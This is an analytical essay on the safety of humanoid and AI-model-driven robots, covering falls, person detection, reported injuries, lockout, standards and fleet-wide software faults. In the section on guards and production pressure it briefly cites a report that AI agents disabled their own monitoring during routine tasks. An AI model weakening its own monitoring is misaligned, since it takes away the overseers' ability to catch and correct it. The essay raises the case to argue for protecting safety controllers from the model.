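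Stopping a fixed arm when a signal disappears is good practice, because a broken cable then leaves the arm still. But when Digit stopped in response to a communication fault, it fell. This could happen even if the robot itself was working properly and nobody was in danger beforehand.

Agility next put the safety controller inside the robot. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the safety functions meet performance level d. Digit also gained a category 1 stop, which it uses if it loses communication. After someone presses the emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

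This is a considerable improvement, but a controlled stop works only if the robot can still balance. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes how Agility used simulation to develop a learned model that controls Digit's whole body. The stop probably relies on that model. If so, a simple, certified computer triggers the stop, but a much more complicated program has to carry it out. If the balance software fails, the safety controller can either cut the power and let the robot fall, or leave it moving under faulty control.

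A slippery floor, a hard push or a broken leg joint could also make the robot fall, even if the safety controller works perfectly. The controller's level d rating covers only the electronics that command the stop, so it does not mean that the robot falls less than once in a million hours.

Agility did not consider these measures sufficient either, and it kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers, partly because of the risk of falls. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, has been reluctant to go near walking robots since a Digit fell close to him, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*. Ten feet (about three metres) is a sensible margin for a machine of roughly human height that may take a step or two before it falls.

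### Digit 5 and the end of the barrier

Barriers take up a lot of space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres. The enclosed robots also could not carry anything from one part of the building to another.

On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot can walk out of someone's way, stops or sits down when necessary to avoid a collision, and uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot works in the same space as people but at a safe distance. This is closer to speed and separation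 monitoring than to the force limiting used in robot arms that may touch people.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Kneeling makes the robot less hazardous and is not a sign of fear. A robot whose centre of mass is at 0.4 metres instead of 0.9 has less than half as much energy to release in a fall, and one resting securely on the floor may not need its motors to stay up.

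But sitting down takes time. If a robot needed two seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before it finished, so the robot would have to detect people from further away than that. This may not be possible at a blind corner, where someone who appears two metres away would reach the robot in 1.25 seconds, before it has sat down.

Sensors outside the robot could give it more warning. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that give Digit information about people beyond what its own sensors detect, and on a handheld pendant for stopping it. Cameras in the building could cover the corner, but their information has to reach the robot over a link that can fail. The earlier Digit fell when it lost its connection. With the newer controlled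 stop, a lost connection should interrupt production without endangering anyone.

Digit 5 will ship in 2027, so it has no record of routine work among people. Agility says its robots have run for more than 65,000 hours at nine current customer sites and elsewhere. Even without a single dangerous failure, those hours would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such failures occur less than once in about 22,000 hours, while the limit for level d is one in a million hours. The earlier robots also worked behind barriers, so their hours are poor evidence about sharing a floor with people.

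Legs make all of this harder. Claims Journal, which carried a Bloomberg report, describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger risk near people than similar robots on wheels. A robot with a wide wheeled base can stand without power, so an ordinary stop works. (Some wheeled robots also balance, and they have the same problem as Digit.)

### When a model has to detect the person

Digit 5 can sit down in time only if something detects the person first. A light curtain reacts to a box as well as to a person, but Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, explained in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that a humanoid coming down an aisle first has to recognise that she is a human and "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. If the robot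 misidentifies what it detects, it can therefore react wrongly or not react.

Digit 5 runs its detection software on a computer from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In announcing Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and software for robot safety, NVIDIA (2026) named Agility as the first company to use it. The package has several parts:

- IGX Thor, the computer inside the robot, processes the sensor data and has built-in safety functions.
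- Halos Core is the software that supports safety-related functions on that computer.
- The Outside-In Safety Blueprint is a design for using external cameras and AI to change a robot's behaviour, for example when a person approaches.
- The Inspection Lab checks companies' systems before they apply to an independent body for certification.

A safety-rated computer can detect corrupt memory or a camera that has stopped sending images, but these checks don't show whether the detection model has missed a person. Someone may be kneeling behind a rack or hidden by the bin in the robot's arms, and the model can fail to detect them even when every component is working correctly.

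The required accuracy is very high. Suppose people come close to a robot ten times an hour. To keep dangerous misses below one in a million hours, the model could overlook a person in at most one of every ten million encounters. A model that detected people in 99.99 per cent of encounters would miss someone every 1,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the limit. This comparison is rough, because many misses would be harmless. The robot might be standing still or walking the other way. Taking more images may not help much. A camera may take 30 a second, but if a box hides the person, the model is likely to fail on all of them.

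Still, detecting people is a far more manageable task for a model than ensuring that every movement is safe, because it has a right answer that testers can check. They can record difficult scenes once and run each new version of the software on them before installing it on a robot. Engineers can also combine the model with a laser scanner, which detects a person as an obstacle even if the model doesn't recognise them.

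Agility says that using AI in this role requires measuring how well the models perform, detecting when they fail, and continuing to monitor them in use, since conditions may differ from those the developers anticipated. The company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the subject.

Before Digit 5 came out, Johnson told McKinsey that cooperative safety was "a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it". In June 2026, NVIDIA still described independent certification as a future step that would follow the two companies' work in the Inspection Lab to bring Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity into line with the relevant standards. Certification would be much better evidence than Johnson's statement, particularly if the certifier published how often the system fails to detect people and in which situations.

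### The injuries so far

The best-known injuries from humanoids happened at tests and shows in China, and most information about them comes from short videos. All three cases below involved robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Their relevance to model-driven robots depends on what determined the movement, which could have been a stored routine, a remote operator, a learned controller that only handles balance, or a foundation model that selects the robot's actions.

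In December 2025 a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, kicked an engineer during a test, and he crouched down in pain. The robot was under remote control, copying his movements through motion capture. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects press reports that give different causes. One attributes the kick to a delay between the man's movement and the robot's, and another to an error in measuring distance. If the delay was responsible, the robot made the intended kick, but after the man had moved into its path. He could have avoided it by standing out of the robot's reach, since motion capture doesn't require the person to be close.

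In a video that spread in February 2026, a second G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, and a man who seems to have been its operator tried to catch it. The robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground, and a foot struck him in the nose, which bled heavily. Landymore, in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, quotes Eren Chen, who shared the footage and blamed the way Unitree trains its robots to do "whatever it takes to stand up". Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot maker, so he may be biased. But Landymore notes that other videos show G1s thrashing the same way after a fall, though they don't do it every time.

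Chen's explanation is plausible. Developers often train balance controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries movements and receives a reward for those that work. If the reward depends on getting up quickly and the simulation contains no people, nothing in training teaches the controller to keep the robot's legs close to its body. The performance may have followed a stored routine, but the kick probably came from a learned recovery controller.

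Once a humanoid is lying on the floor, cutting its power is safe again. The robot could therefore stay down until a person confirmed that nobody was near, just as a fenced cell stays stopped until someone presses its reset button. In this accident, that rule would not have spared the man the fall, but it would probably have prevented the kick.

The most serious of the three injuries was to a five-year-old girl at the Xiangyang Science and Technology Museum in Hubei. A Unitree humanoid performing martial arts kicked her in the face, and she lost four teeth. The family and the museum's operator reached a settlement, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*. The entry refers to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", but software wrote the summary, which does not establish how the museum controlled the robot. A martial arts show is most likely a stored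 routine with a balance controller underneath. If so, the accident resembles those with the oldest industrial robots, in which a machine repeated a fixed movement while someone stood in the way. A barrier a few metres from the robot would have prevented it.

A widely shared video from 2025 shows a larger Unitree robot, the H1, thrashing its arms and legs while hanging from a stand. Apparently nobody was injured. The cause is uncertain, but a balance controller could produce this motion if it runs while the robot's feet are off the ground. Its corrections have no effect on the robot's tilt, so it may keep making larger ones.

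None of these robots was clearly controlled by a foundation model. We can learn from these cases about strong, fast legs and balance software, but almost nothing about how foundation models choose movements. The cases are also a poor sample, because people record shows and share the funniest or most alarming clips, while companies have little reason to publish what happens in their own laboratories.

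### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, has made detailed allegations about such a laboratory. Figure AI is the start-up whose humanoids sorted packages in a live stream in 2026. Gruendel sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

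*'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil, 2025) summarises Gruendel's complaint. He says that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash about six millimetres deep in the steel. By his account, staff stood close to the robots without barriers, proper training or reliable emergency stops. He alleges that the company dropped a project to certify the emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

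Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says the company cited a change in business direction when it dismissed him, weeks after giving him a raise and a good review. If documents confirm his account, they would weaken Figure's explanation for the dismissal, but they would not prove his technical claims, which depend on test records and witnesses. As of early December 2026, the case appears unresolved.

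The force allegation is believable, since a humanoid needs powerful motors to lift loads and recover its balance. How much it matters depends on where and how the robot struck the test device, because pain thresholds differ greatly between parts of the body. Twenty times the chest limit, for example, would be 5,600 newtons. The allegations about barriers and emergency stops matter more for safety, because presses and welding robots can also break a skull, and factories manage that risk by keeping people away from the machines.

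A model might have been running the robot in the refrigerator incident, since Figure has developed its own vision-language-action model, Helix. But Kalil's summary doesn't establish what was controlling the arm. A joint controller, a test program or a faulty sensor could equally have been responsible.

### Standards for robots that can fall

The international standard for industrial robots doesn't yet have a counterpart for robots that need power to stay upright, but one is being developed, called ISO 25785-1. ISO says it covers industrial robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early version on which national standards bodies comment. Automation World reported in July 2025 that it was expected to be finished within four years, which would mean by mid-2029.

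Agility proposed the standard and helps lead the work on it. The company probably has more experience with humanoids in factories than any other committee member, but it also has an interest in rules that its own robot can meet. The committee works by consensus across the industry, which should limit Agility's influence.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict access, so it would not have covered the museum or the show with the crowd. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls, which may rule out the motion-capture test. Nor does it cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. A second part will deal with how companies install these robots for particular jobs. With fixed arms, companies make many of the important decisions during installation, including the layout of the cell.

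China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth describes a simulated environment in which companies can test different robots under the same conditions. Most of the figures that Beijing Daily reports concern performance. For instance, a robot should succeed at least 90 per cent of the time when picking up rigid objects, and should walk at least one metre per second on level ground without a load. E Lei calls such figures minimums.

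The figure most relevant to safety is a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half a strolling pace. Beijing Daily calls it a "red line" but also a recommended maximum, which is weaker. Lower speed helps, but if a 70-kilogram robot walked into someone's chest at that speed as a single rigid mass, the collision formula gives a force of about 400 newtons, well above the limit of 280. Bent arms and flexible joints would reduce that force.

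The speed limit does even less to reduce the danger from falls. At 0.5 metres per second, the same robot has about nine joules of kinetic energy, but it can release 620 joules by falling over. Limiting the height and weight of robots near people, or requiring them to crouch, would reduce the energy released in a fall.

The United States is at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026, NIOSH published a request for information on humanoid robots through its robotics research centre. The request proposes no rules and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the institute lists eight questions, including which hazards deserve the most attention, how the risks compare with those of other robots, and which tests would show how safe a humanoid is under realistic conditions. NIOSH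 also notes that humanoids may raise questions that experience with fixed industrial robots doesn't fully answer.

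## Which old accident patterns are likely to recur

None of the humanoids that have hurt people was clearly under a foundation model's control, so a forecast about model-driven robots has to start from the older accidents. Those accidents show five recurring patterns. People went within a robot's reach to fix something, robots restarted while people were there, and workers or managers bypassed safety guards to save time. People and machines acted without information about what others nearby were doing, and people assumed a robot was safe because it was standing still.

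Each accident pattern had a cause, which using an AI model to run the robot may remove, leave unchanged or strengthen. A forecast is of little use unless evidence could prove it wrong. For some of these patterns, the natural test is to compare the forecast with the first 30 serious injuries involving model-driven robots for which investigators record what the person was doing, whether the robot had been moving and which guards were working.

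### Going in to fix something

People entered robot cells because the machine could not deal with a small fault, such as a crooked part or a dusty sensor. At least 24 of the 41 deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, Patrick Davison, who directed standards work at the Robotic Industries Association, calls serious injuries during production "very unlikely". He says the industry talks too little about installation, maintenance and troubleshooting.

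A general-purpose model removes some of the reasons for people to enter a robot's cell. The robot can pick up a bracket that lies five centimetres out of place, and nobody has to stand beside the arm to teach it a path. Figure AI's package-sorting stream is the best public evidence that this works for long periods. Brett Adcock, the company's chief executive, said the robots ran for around 50 hours without intervention or remote control, according to The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026). The run eventually lasted 200 hours without a hardware failure, as heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports. Statistically, 200 hours without a failure are compatible with up to one failure every 67 hours, or about 130 a year at a station that runs around the clock. By comparison, changing welding tips alone could take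 an Ajin operator into a cell more than a thousand times a year.

A robot's welding tips, cables and gearboxes wear out no matter what controls it, and a robot that relies on cameras needs clean lenses. A humanoid hand also has many more small joints that can fail than a two-fingered gripper. Layne expects falling prices to bring robots into smaller businesses, which may have no maintenance staff with lockout training.

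People will therefore probably enter each robot's fenced area less often for non-routine work such as maintenance, but these entries will still account for a large share of the serious injuries at fenced robots. This forecast is wrong if fewer than ten of the first 30 such injuries happen during non-routine entry. If the true share were half, a result that low would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. On an open floor, people are near the robot all day, so maintenance could account for a smaller share of injuries without becoming any safer. Injuries per maintenance job would be a better measure there.

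### When a robot clears its own jams

Self-recovery is the hardest case to judge, because it reduces how often people need to enter the robot's work area but can make the remaining entries more dangerous. It is also developing quickly. In October 2025, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* found that most such models had no way to detect a failure, and that a failure usually ended the task. By July 2026, Gemini Robotics ER 2 could have a robot retry a failed step without restarting the job. In *Recova* (2026), an AI agent monitors the task, selects a recovery movement, checks that the scene is workable again and resumes. It asks for human help only if no recovery works.

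*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often models controlling a small, inexpensive arm recovered from failures without such an agent. Of the failures that gave them a chance to recover, the best model, π0.5, recovered from 31 per cent and the weakest from 3 per cent. ACT, an older and simpler model, recovered from two of 31 such failures. It got stuck repeating itself in 49 test runs and completed the task in only 27.

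Suppose a robot clears a share *r* of its failures itself, and each remaining entry becomes *k* times as dangerous. The total risk from entries is (1 − *r*) × *k* times the old risk, so people are safer only if *k* is less than 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). The table applies this to a robot that fails 19 times a shift, the rate calculated earlier from the Mercedes trial, and assumes a person has to clear every failure the robot doesn't.

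| Failures the robot clears itself | Entries left per shift | Rise in danger per entry that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 13 | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 1.9 | 10 times |
| 99% | 0.2 | 100 times |

An entry could easily become 1.4 times as dangerous. The remaining jams are the difficult ones, which require a person to reach further in and stay longer, and someone who enters once a month may forget part of the procedure. But rare entries are less likely to become a careless habit, the way entries did at Ajin, and lockout then reduces production very little.

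The biggest danger is a robot that retries without being told to. After a jam, a conventional robot often stays stopped until someone clears the jam, although doing so may restart the robot. A robot with self-recovery may stand still for a few seconds and then try again while the jam is still there. The 2025 review describes one system that generates a new action after a failure and replans that part of the task if the same failure keeps happening, so a third attempt may look nothing like the first two. The worker who died in 2018 had watched two cycles of the robots before stepping in during the third. Two failed attempts by a model would be an even poorer guide to what it would do next.

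Some failures may not interrupt the robot. *ReCoVLA* (2026) trains a separate recovery movement for each kind of failure seen in simulation. If the monitoring model doesn't recognise a failure, the robot's usual model carries on. That is reasonable for a misplaced object in a laboratory, but a person trapped against a post is unlikely to be on a list of handling errors. The robot might therefore keep pushing, as the die-cast robot did in 1984. A limit on force or pushing time, enforced by the safety controller, would protect people from both robots.

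The remedy for unprompted retries is to limit when a robot may restart itself. It could retry on its own as long as nobody can be within reach, but once it has requested help or someone has opened the gate, only a person outside the cell could restart it. An interlocked gate with a separate reset already enforces much of this rule, so self-recovery should reduce injuries in a well-fenced cell. On an open floor without a gate, the rule depends on detecting the person, and a robot that recovers from only a third of its failures could well leave workers worse off.

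### Restarts with more possible causes

A robot can restart unexpectedly only if its power is on and something sets it moving. Layne mentions two examples besides the Washington forklift. In one, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. In the other, a moulding machine cycled automatically while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools.

Engineers can list the signals that start a stored program, but not everything that could make a robot move while a model is running it, because any change in the camera images may lead to a movement. The robot may also start when the model finishes reasoning or when a distant operator sends an instruction. In Google's own example of safe behaviour, Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid if someone comes close and lets it resume automatically after everyone has left. OSHA's guidance allows automatic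 resumption if the area is certain to be clear, but a model can't reliably rule out a technician kneeling behind a rack, and Google DeepMind doesn't offer person detection as a safety-rated function.

The old safeguards still work, since a personal lock on the power switch prevents a start whatever would have caused it. Grainger College of Engineering's *Robotics Safety* also requires that robots be designed not to restart automatically after a power interruption, and the same rule makes sense after a software update. But companies will be tempted to give up manual resets, because a robot that needs one every time someone walks past is not very autonomous. Restarts are therefore very likely to injure people again. This prediction would be wrong if fewer than three of the first 30 injuries involved a robot that had been standing still.

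### Lockout for a robot with a battery and a remote operator

A worker locks out a fixed arm at the switch that connects it to the building's power supply, but a mobile robot carries its energy in a battery. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that industry standards treat one kilowatt-hour as the threshold for a large battery, and that a humanoid's battery may exceed it many times over. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, almost 6,000 times the energy that the 70-kilogram robot in the earlier example releases by falling over. Someone in another building may also be able to start the robot.

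Under US rules, switching a robot off remotely does not count as lockout. SHRM's *Robotic Systems Compel OSHA to Consider Revising Lockout/Tagout Standard* explains that lockout requires a device that isolates the energy, and that push buttons and selector switches do not qualify. A pause command sent over a network does not qualify either. Running on a battery does not exempt a robot. UC Riverside's *Hazardous Energies Control and Lockout/Tagout* lists equipment with battery systems, motorised carts and forklifts among the machines that need energy control.

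For a battery-powered humanoid, the usual steps would become:

1. Put the robot in a posture it can hold without power, such as lying down.
2. Open a switch on the robot between the battery and the motors, and fasten it open with a personal lock.
3. Release any energy left in capacitors, springs or raised limbs.
4. Try to start the robot from the pendant, the remote console and any other place that can send it commands.
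5. Keep other robots out of the area, since the lock stops only one.

If the switch disconnects the motors from the battery, it no longer matters how many people or programs can send commands. If the computer has its own power supply, it can stay on, so the robot doesn't have to lose its map or reload its model. A case study in OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* covers a similar problem, with a robot whose computer lost its memory without power. OSHA grants no exemption and suggests rewiring the robot.

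With the computer on, however, the robot can receive an update while someone is repairing it. The robot may then behave differently when the worker removes the lock and restarts it. It should therefore stay still and under local control when it restarts, and someone should test the new software before anyone works within its reach.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that when a robot loses permission to act, stopping halfway through an action can create a risk of its own. The robot might be holding a heavy box above an aisle, for example. The article recommends defining an approved way to end each action, withdrawing permission at random moments to test it, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. These tests would be valuable for robots that take orders over a network. Ending a task properly can prepare for lockout but can't replace it, because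 the robot may still have power.

OSHA's lockout rule may change. An OSHA presentation lists computer-based controls among the newer ways of controlling energy that conflict with the rule, and according to SHRM, the agency recognises that control-circuit devices may be at least as safe as the isolating devices it now requires. There is a good argument for a faster method, since an operator who skips a three-minute lockout might use a key that takes five seconds. For a remotely controlled robot, though, the key would have to let the person beside the machine block everyone else from controlling it, with no way to override the block from a distance.

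### Guards and production pressure

Ajin's workers skipped lockout because it took time at every entry, and their supervisors tolerated it. Using an AI model to run the robot doesn't change the deadlines or the supervision. Written rules are also weak evidence of what workers do. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires lockout even for clearing jams and housekeeping in a robot cell, but Ajin had a written procedure too, and its workers still skipped lockout.

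If people need to enter a robot's work area less often, they have less reason to defeat its guards. But guards that use a model to detect people create a new reason, because they sometimes stop the robot when nobody is there. A detector that analyses 30 images a second and wrongly reports a person in one image out of 100,000 stops the robot about once an hour. Managers could make the detector less sensitive to reduce these stops, and an inspector would find no physical sign of the change, such as tape on a switch.

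FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems, argues in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction* that better guards can remove the conflict between safety and performance. It says that safety "must never be a burden that detracts from performance". This is a sound design goal, since the light curtain at Ajin let operators wipe some sensors quickly and safely. But a plant manager who took it as an instruction would be close to the thinking that led Deco-Pak to disable its guards.

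The software may also weaken safeguards without a manager deciding that it should. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), software agents have weakened their own monitoring while doing routine tasks. A robot's model should therefore be unable to change the safety controller or its settings.

People will almost certainly keep disabling or loosening guards at some sites, so it is more useful to predict how common this will be. Unannounced inspections could test that prediction. If inspectors found a disabled or loosened guard at fewer than one in 20 sites with model-driven robots, production pressure would have become a much smaller problem than the old cases suggest.

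### More people and machines to coordinate

The co-worker who reset the machine in December 2024 and the robot that killed Wanda Holbrook both lacked information about the victim.

General-purpose models add more people and robots to such situations. Google designed ER 2 to talk with people and to let different robots hand work to each other, and its demonstration pairs the Apollo 2 humanoid with a two-armed robot. If a robot acts on spoken instructions, anyone within earshot can start it. On Holbrook's line, engineers could make each door stop all the zones involved because the robots met at known places. If robots decide where to meet during the job, opening any door may have to stop every robot.

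Building sites will be even harder, because the layout changes and several firms may work there at once. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Highlights Emerging Safety Risks of Construction Robotics* (2026) reports that researchers want more attention to changing site conditions and to how people and robots interact.

Better communication could prevent some coordination accidents. A robot could announce its next action before starting, and fleet software could show everyone which machines are under repair. Warehouses already coordinate hundreds of vehicles this way. Coordination accidents will probably still become more common, though this forecast is less certain than the one about restarts. To test it, companies could compare unplanned starts and near misses per robot-hour at sites where robots work alone and sites where they share tasks. If the rates were similar, the forecast would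 be wrong.

### Trusting a robot because it is still

People have long had trouble telling whether a motionless robot arm is off or waiting. A model-driven robot has more reasons to wait. It may be computing, pausing between retries or waiting for a remote operator to respond, and these all look the same from outside. Google says ER 2 can plan while the robot moves, avoiding many "stop-and-think" pauses. That should help, but if pauses become rare, people may be more likely to mistake one for a shutdown.

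Robots that balance could make workers less likely to mistake a motionless robot for one that is switched off. A humanoid standing on its own feet is always powered, and workers have no rule that simple for a robot arm. The rule doesn't help when the humanoid is sitting, because it may be off or about to stand up.

Workers may also make a different mistake. Someone who has seen a robot stop for them many times may assume that it has detected them this time. This is more dangerous than thinking the robot is off, because the person may walk in front of it while it is moving. In a request for information, NIOSH asked about workers' trust in humanoids, so better evidence may follow.

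Researchers could test this forecast without waiting for accidents by showing workers a series of stopped robots, some locked out and some only paused, and asking which could move. If workers wrongly called fewer than one in 20 of the paused robots safe, clear lights and sounds would have largely solved the problem.

### Three views of the danger

#### Energy and access

Michael Bearman of the warehouse robot maker Vecna Robotics argues that AI should never decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, he calls for an independent safety layer that follows fixed, verifiable logic and works even when the navigation model is wrong about the scene. Davison's emphasis on lockout and guarding fits this view. Layne considers full shutdown and lockout the most effective protection for traditional robots but says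 newer types need research.

In its strongest form, the argument that old patterns will recur is that nearly everyone killed in the old cases died because a powered machine could reach them, not because of how the robot's path was chosen. A padlock that keeps the power off works equally well whatever software the robot runs. Agility Robotics has already used one old remedy on a humanoid robot by adding a safety controller that steps in if the main control system has a bug or "made a bad decision".

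Bearman's article describes a 2018 accident in which a robot at a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation, sending 24 workers to hospital. The robot hit nobody, so neither a speed limit nor a safe distance would have prevented the injuries. Bearman says employers should assess the risks of each site, including what the robot handles. That works if someone can list the objects in advance, which is harder for a robot meant to handle anything.

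#### Broken assumptions

Amir Sharif, founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, thinks the old remedies depend on conditions that are disappearing. In *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026), he argues that standards assume fenced cells and paths that engineers know in advance, but a robot may not perform a learned task the same way twice. He wants a "virtual cell", a boundary around the robot that software adjusts as people and machines move.

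The roboticist Melonee Wise says in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, but a humanoid is valuable because it touches things. In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Richard Hawkins of the University of York and colleagues argue that AI brings unique risks. They say companies should cover ethics, engineering and the AI itself in a single safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

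Sharif's view is strongest where robots work without fences. A fence protects people however the robot moves, but companies buy general-purpose robots partly to do without fences. Sharif and Bearman are closer than they seem, though, because both want a predictable safety system underneath the AI. They disagree more about how to build it. Bearman relies on a certified performance level, while Sharif prefers several cheaper sensors of different kinds, tested as a whole.

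Whether cheaper sensors are enough depends on how often they fail together. If two sensors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. But if one per cent of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a box that hides the person from both, both will miss the person about one time in 90,000.

#### Better perception

Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind is more optimistic, saying the new Gemini Robotics models are better at detecting people nearby and bringing the robot to a safe stop. *Beyond the Collision*, a FORT Robotics article in Machine Design, argues that robots should slow down, reroute or pause according to the situation instead of defaulting to an emergency stop.

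A reliable detector that prevented any restart with a person in the cell could have saved Regina Elsea, Wanda Holbrook and the 18-year-old who died in 2024. Unlike lockout, it would protect people who break the rules or have no lock. Milder reactions also interrupt production less, so managers have less reason to disable them.

But detection doesn't help when a loosened motor releases an arm, or when the job requires the robot to move with someone beside it. It may also encourage companies to remove fences before the detectors are reliable enough. Adding a detector to a fence makes people safer, but replacing the fence with even a very good detector may not.

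### Evidence that would separate them

Deaths are too rare to show soon which of these views is right. At the U.S. rate estimated earlier, about 0.6 deaths per 100,000 robots a year, a fleet of 10,000 model-driven robots would have about one death every 17 years. To find out sooner, companies would need to record entries, near misses and protective stops, along with the hours people spend within reach of the robots.

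The most informative comparison would keep the fence and replace only the stored program with a model. If Bearman is right, injuries per entry should stay about the same, and most should involve a missing lock or a defeated guard. Injuries that happen with every guard working and every limit respected would support Sharif and Hawkins. To test Parada's view, a site could add person detection, change nothing else, and see whether injuries per hour spent near the robot fall.

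For now, the old cases favour Bearman's view wherever a robot still has a fence and a lock. They are a much weaker guide to open floors, where Sharif's objection applies and no one has published an injury rate that could test Parada's.

The percentages below are judgements of how likely each forecast is to pass its test.

| Pattern | What a model does to the cause | Forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
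| Non-routine entry | Weakens it, through fewer jams and less teaching | At least ten of the first 30 serious injuries at fenced robots | 85% |
| Unexpected restart | Strengthens it, through retries, remote commands and automatic resumption | At least three of the first 30 serious injuries | 90% |
| Guards defeated under production pressure | Leaves it mostly unchanged | A disabled or loosened guard at one in 20 inspected sites or more | 80% |
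| Poor coordination | Strengthens it, through shared tasks and more people giving instructions | More unplanned starts and near misses per robot-hour where robots share tasks | 65% |
| Trust in a still robot | Strengthens it for arms, with a mixed effect for humanoids | Workers wrongly call at least one in 20 paused robots safe | 75% |

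## Failures that the old records could not contain

A robot accident usually has one victim. The 77 severe accidents that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022 caused 93 injuries, or about 1.2 per accident, and some people may have suffered more than one injury. An arm bolted to the floor can reach only the people in its cell. The main exception to the one-victim pattern was the warehouse accident with bear repellent, because the spray travelled much further than the robot could reach. Engineers also programmed each line separately, so a wrong position in one program didn't endanger anyone at another plant.

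Model-driven robots can move about, run copies of the same model, and receive updates and instructions over a network, so a single cause can endanger people in many places at once.

### One fault in every machine

Driverless cars provide the best evidence of what happens when many machines share a fault, because one company runs the same software on thousands of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes how cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into motorway construction zones. On 19 April 2026, eight days after a similar case, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in five incidents in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted motorway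 driving again, decided on a recall, and had updated every car by 29 June.

Human drivers miss signs too, but one driver's mistake doesn't mean the next driver will make it. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled cars had the defect. The recall report lists no collisions or injuries. It does show that a company can fix one version of a fault and miss another.

Shared software can also spread a remedy to thousands of machines within hours of one incident, which no factory could have done with separately programmed arms. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars the same day, keeping them off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

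A remedy applied quickly may still be incomplete. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for driving past stopped school buses and had updated them all by 17 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It is unclear whether these incidents happened before or after the 17 November update.

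The number of machines with the same fault can also grow quickly. Waymo's fleet grew by almost 90 per cent in about eight months, as The Next Web (2026) calculated from the flood recall.

A shared fault can make the worst day far worse without changing the average accident rate. Suppose each of 10,000 robots has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure each day. If the failures are independent, an average of one robot fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If a fault in the shared model makes all the robots fail together, the average rate is the same, but all 10,000 fail on a single day about once every 27 years. The accident records would show no dangerous failures until the first such day.

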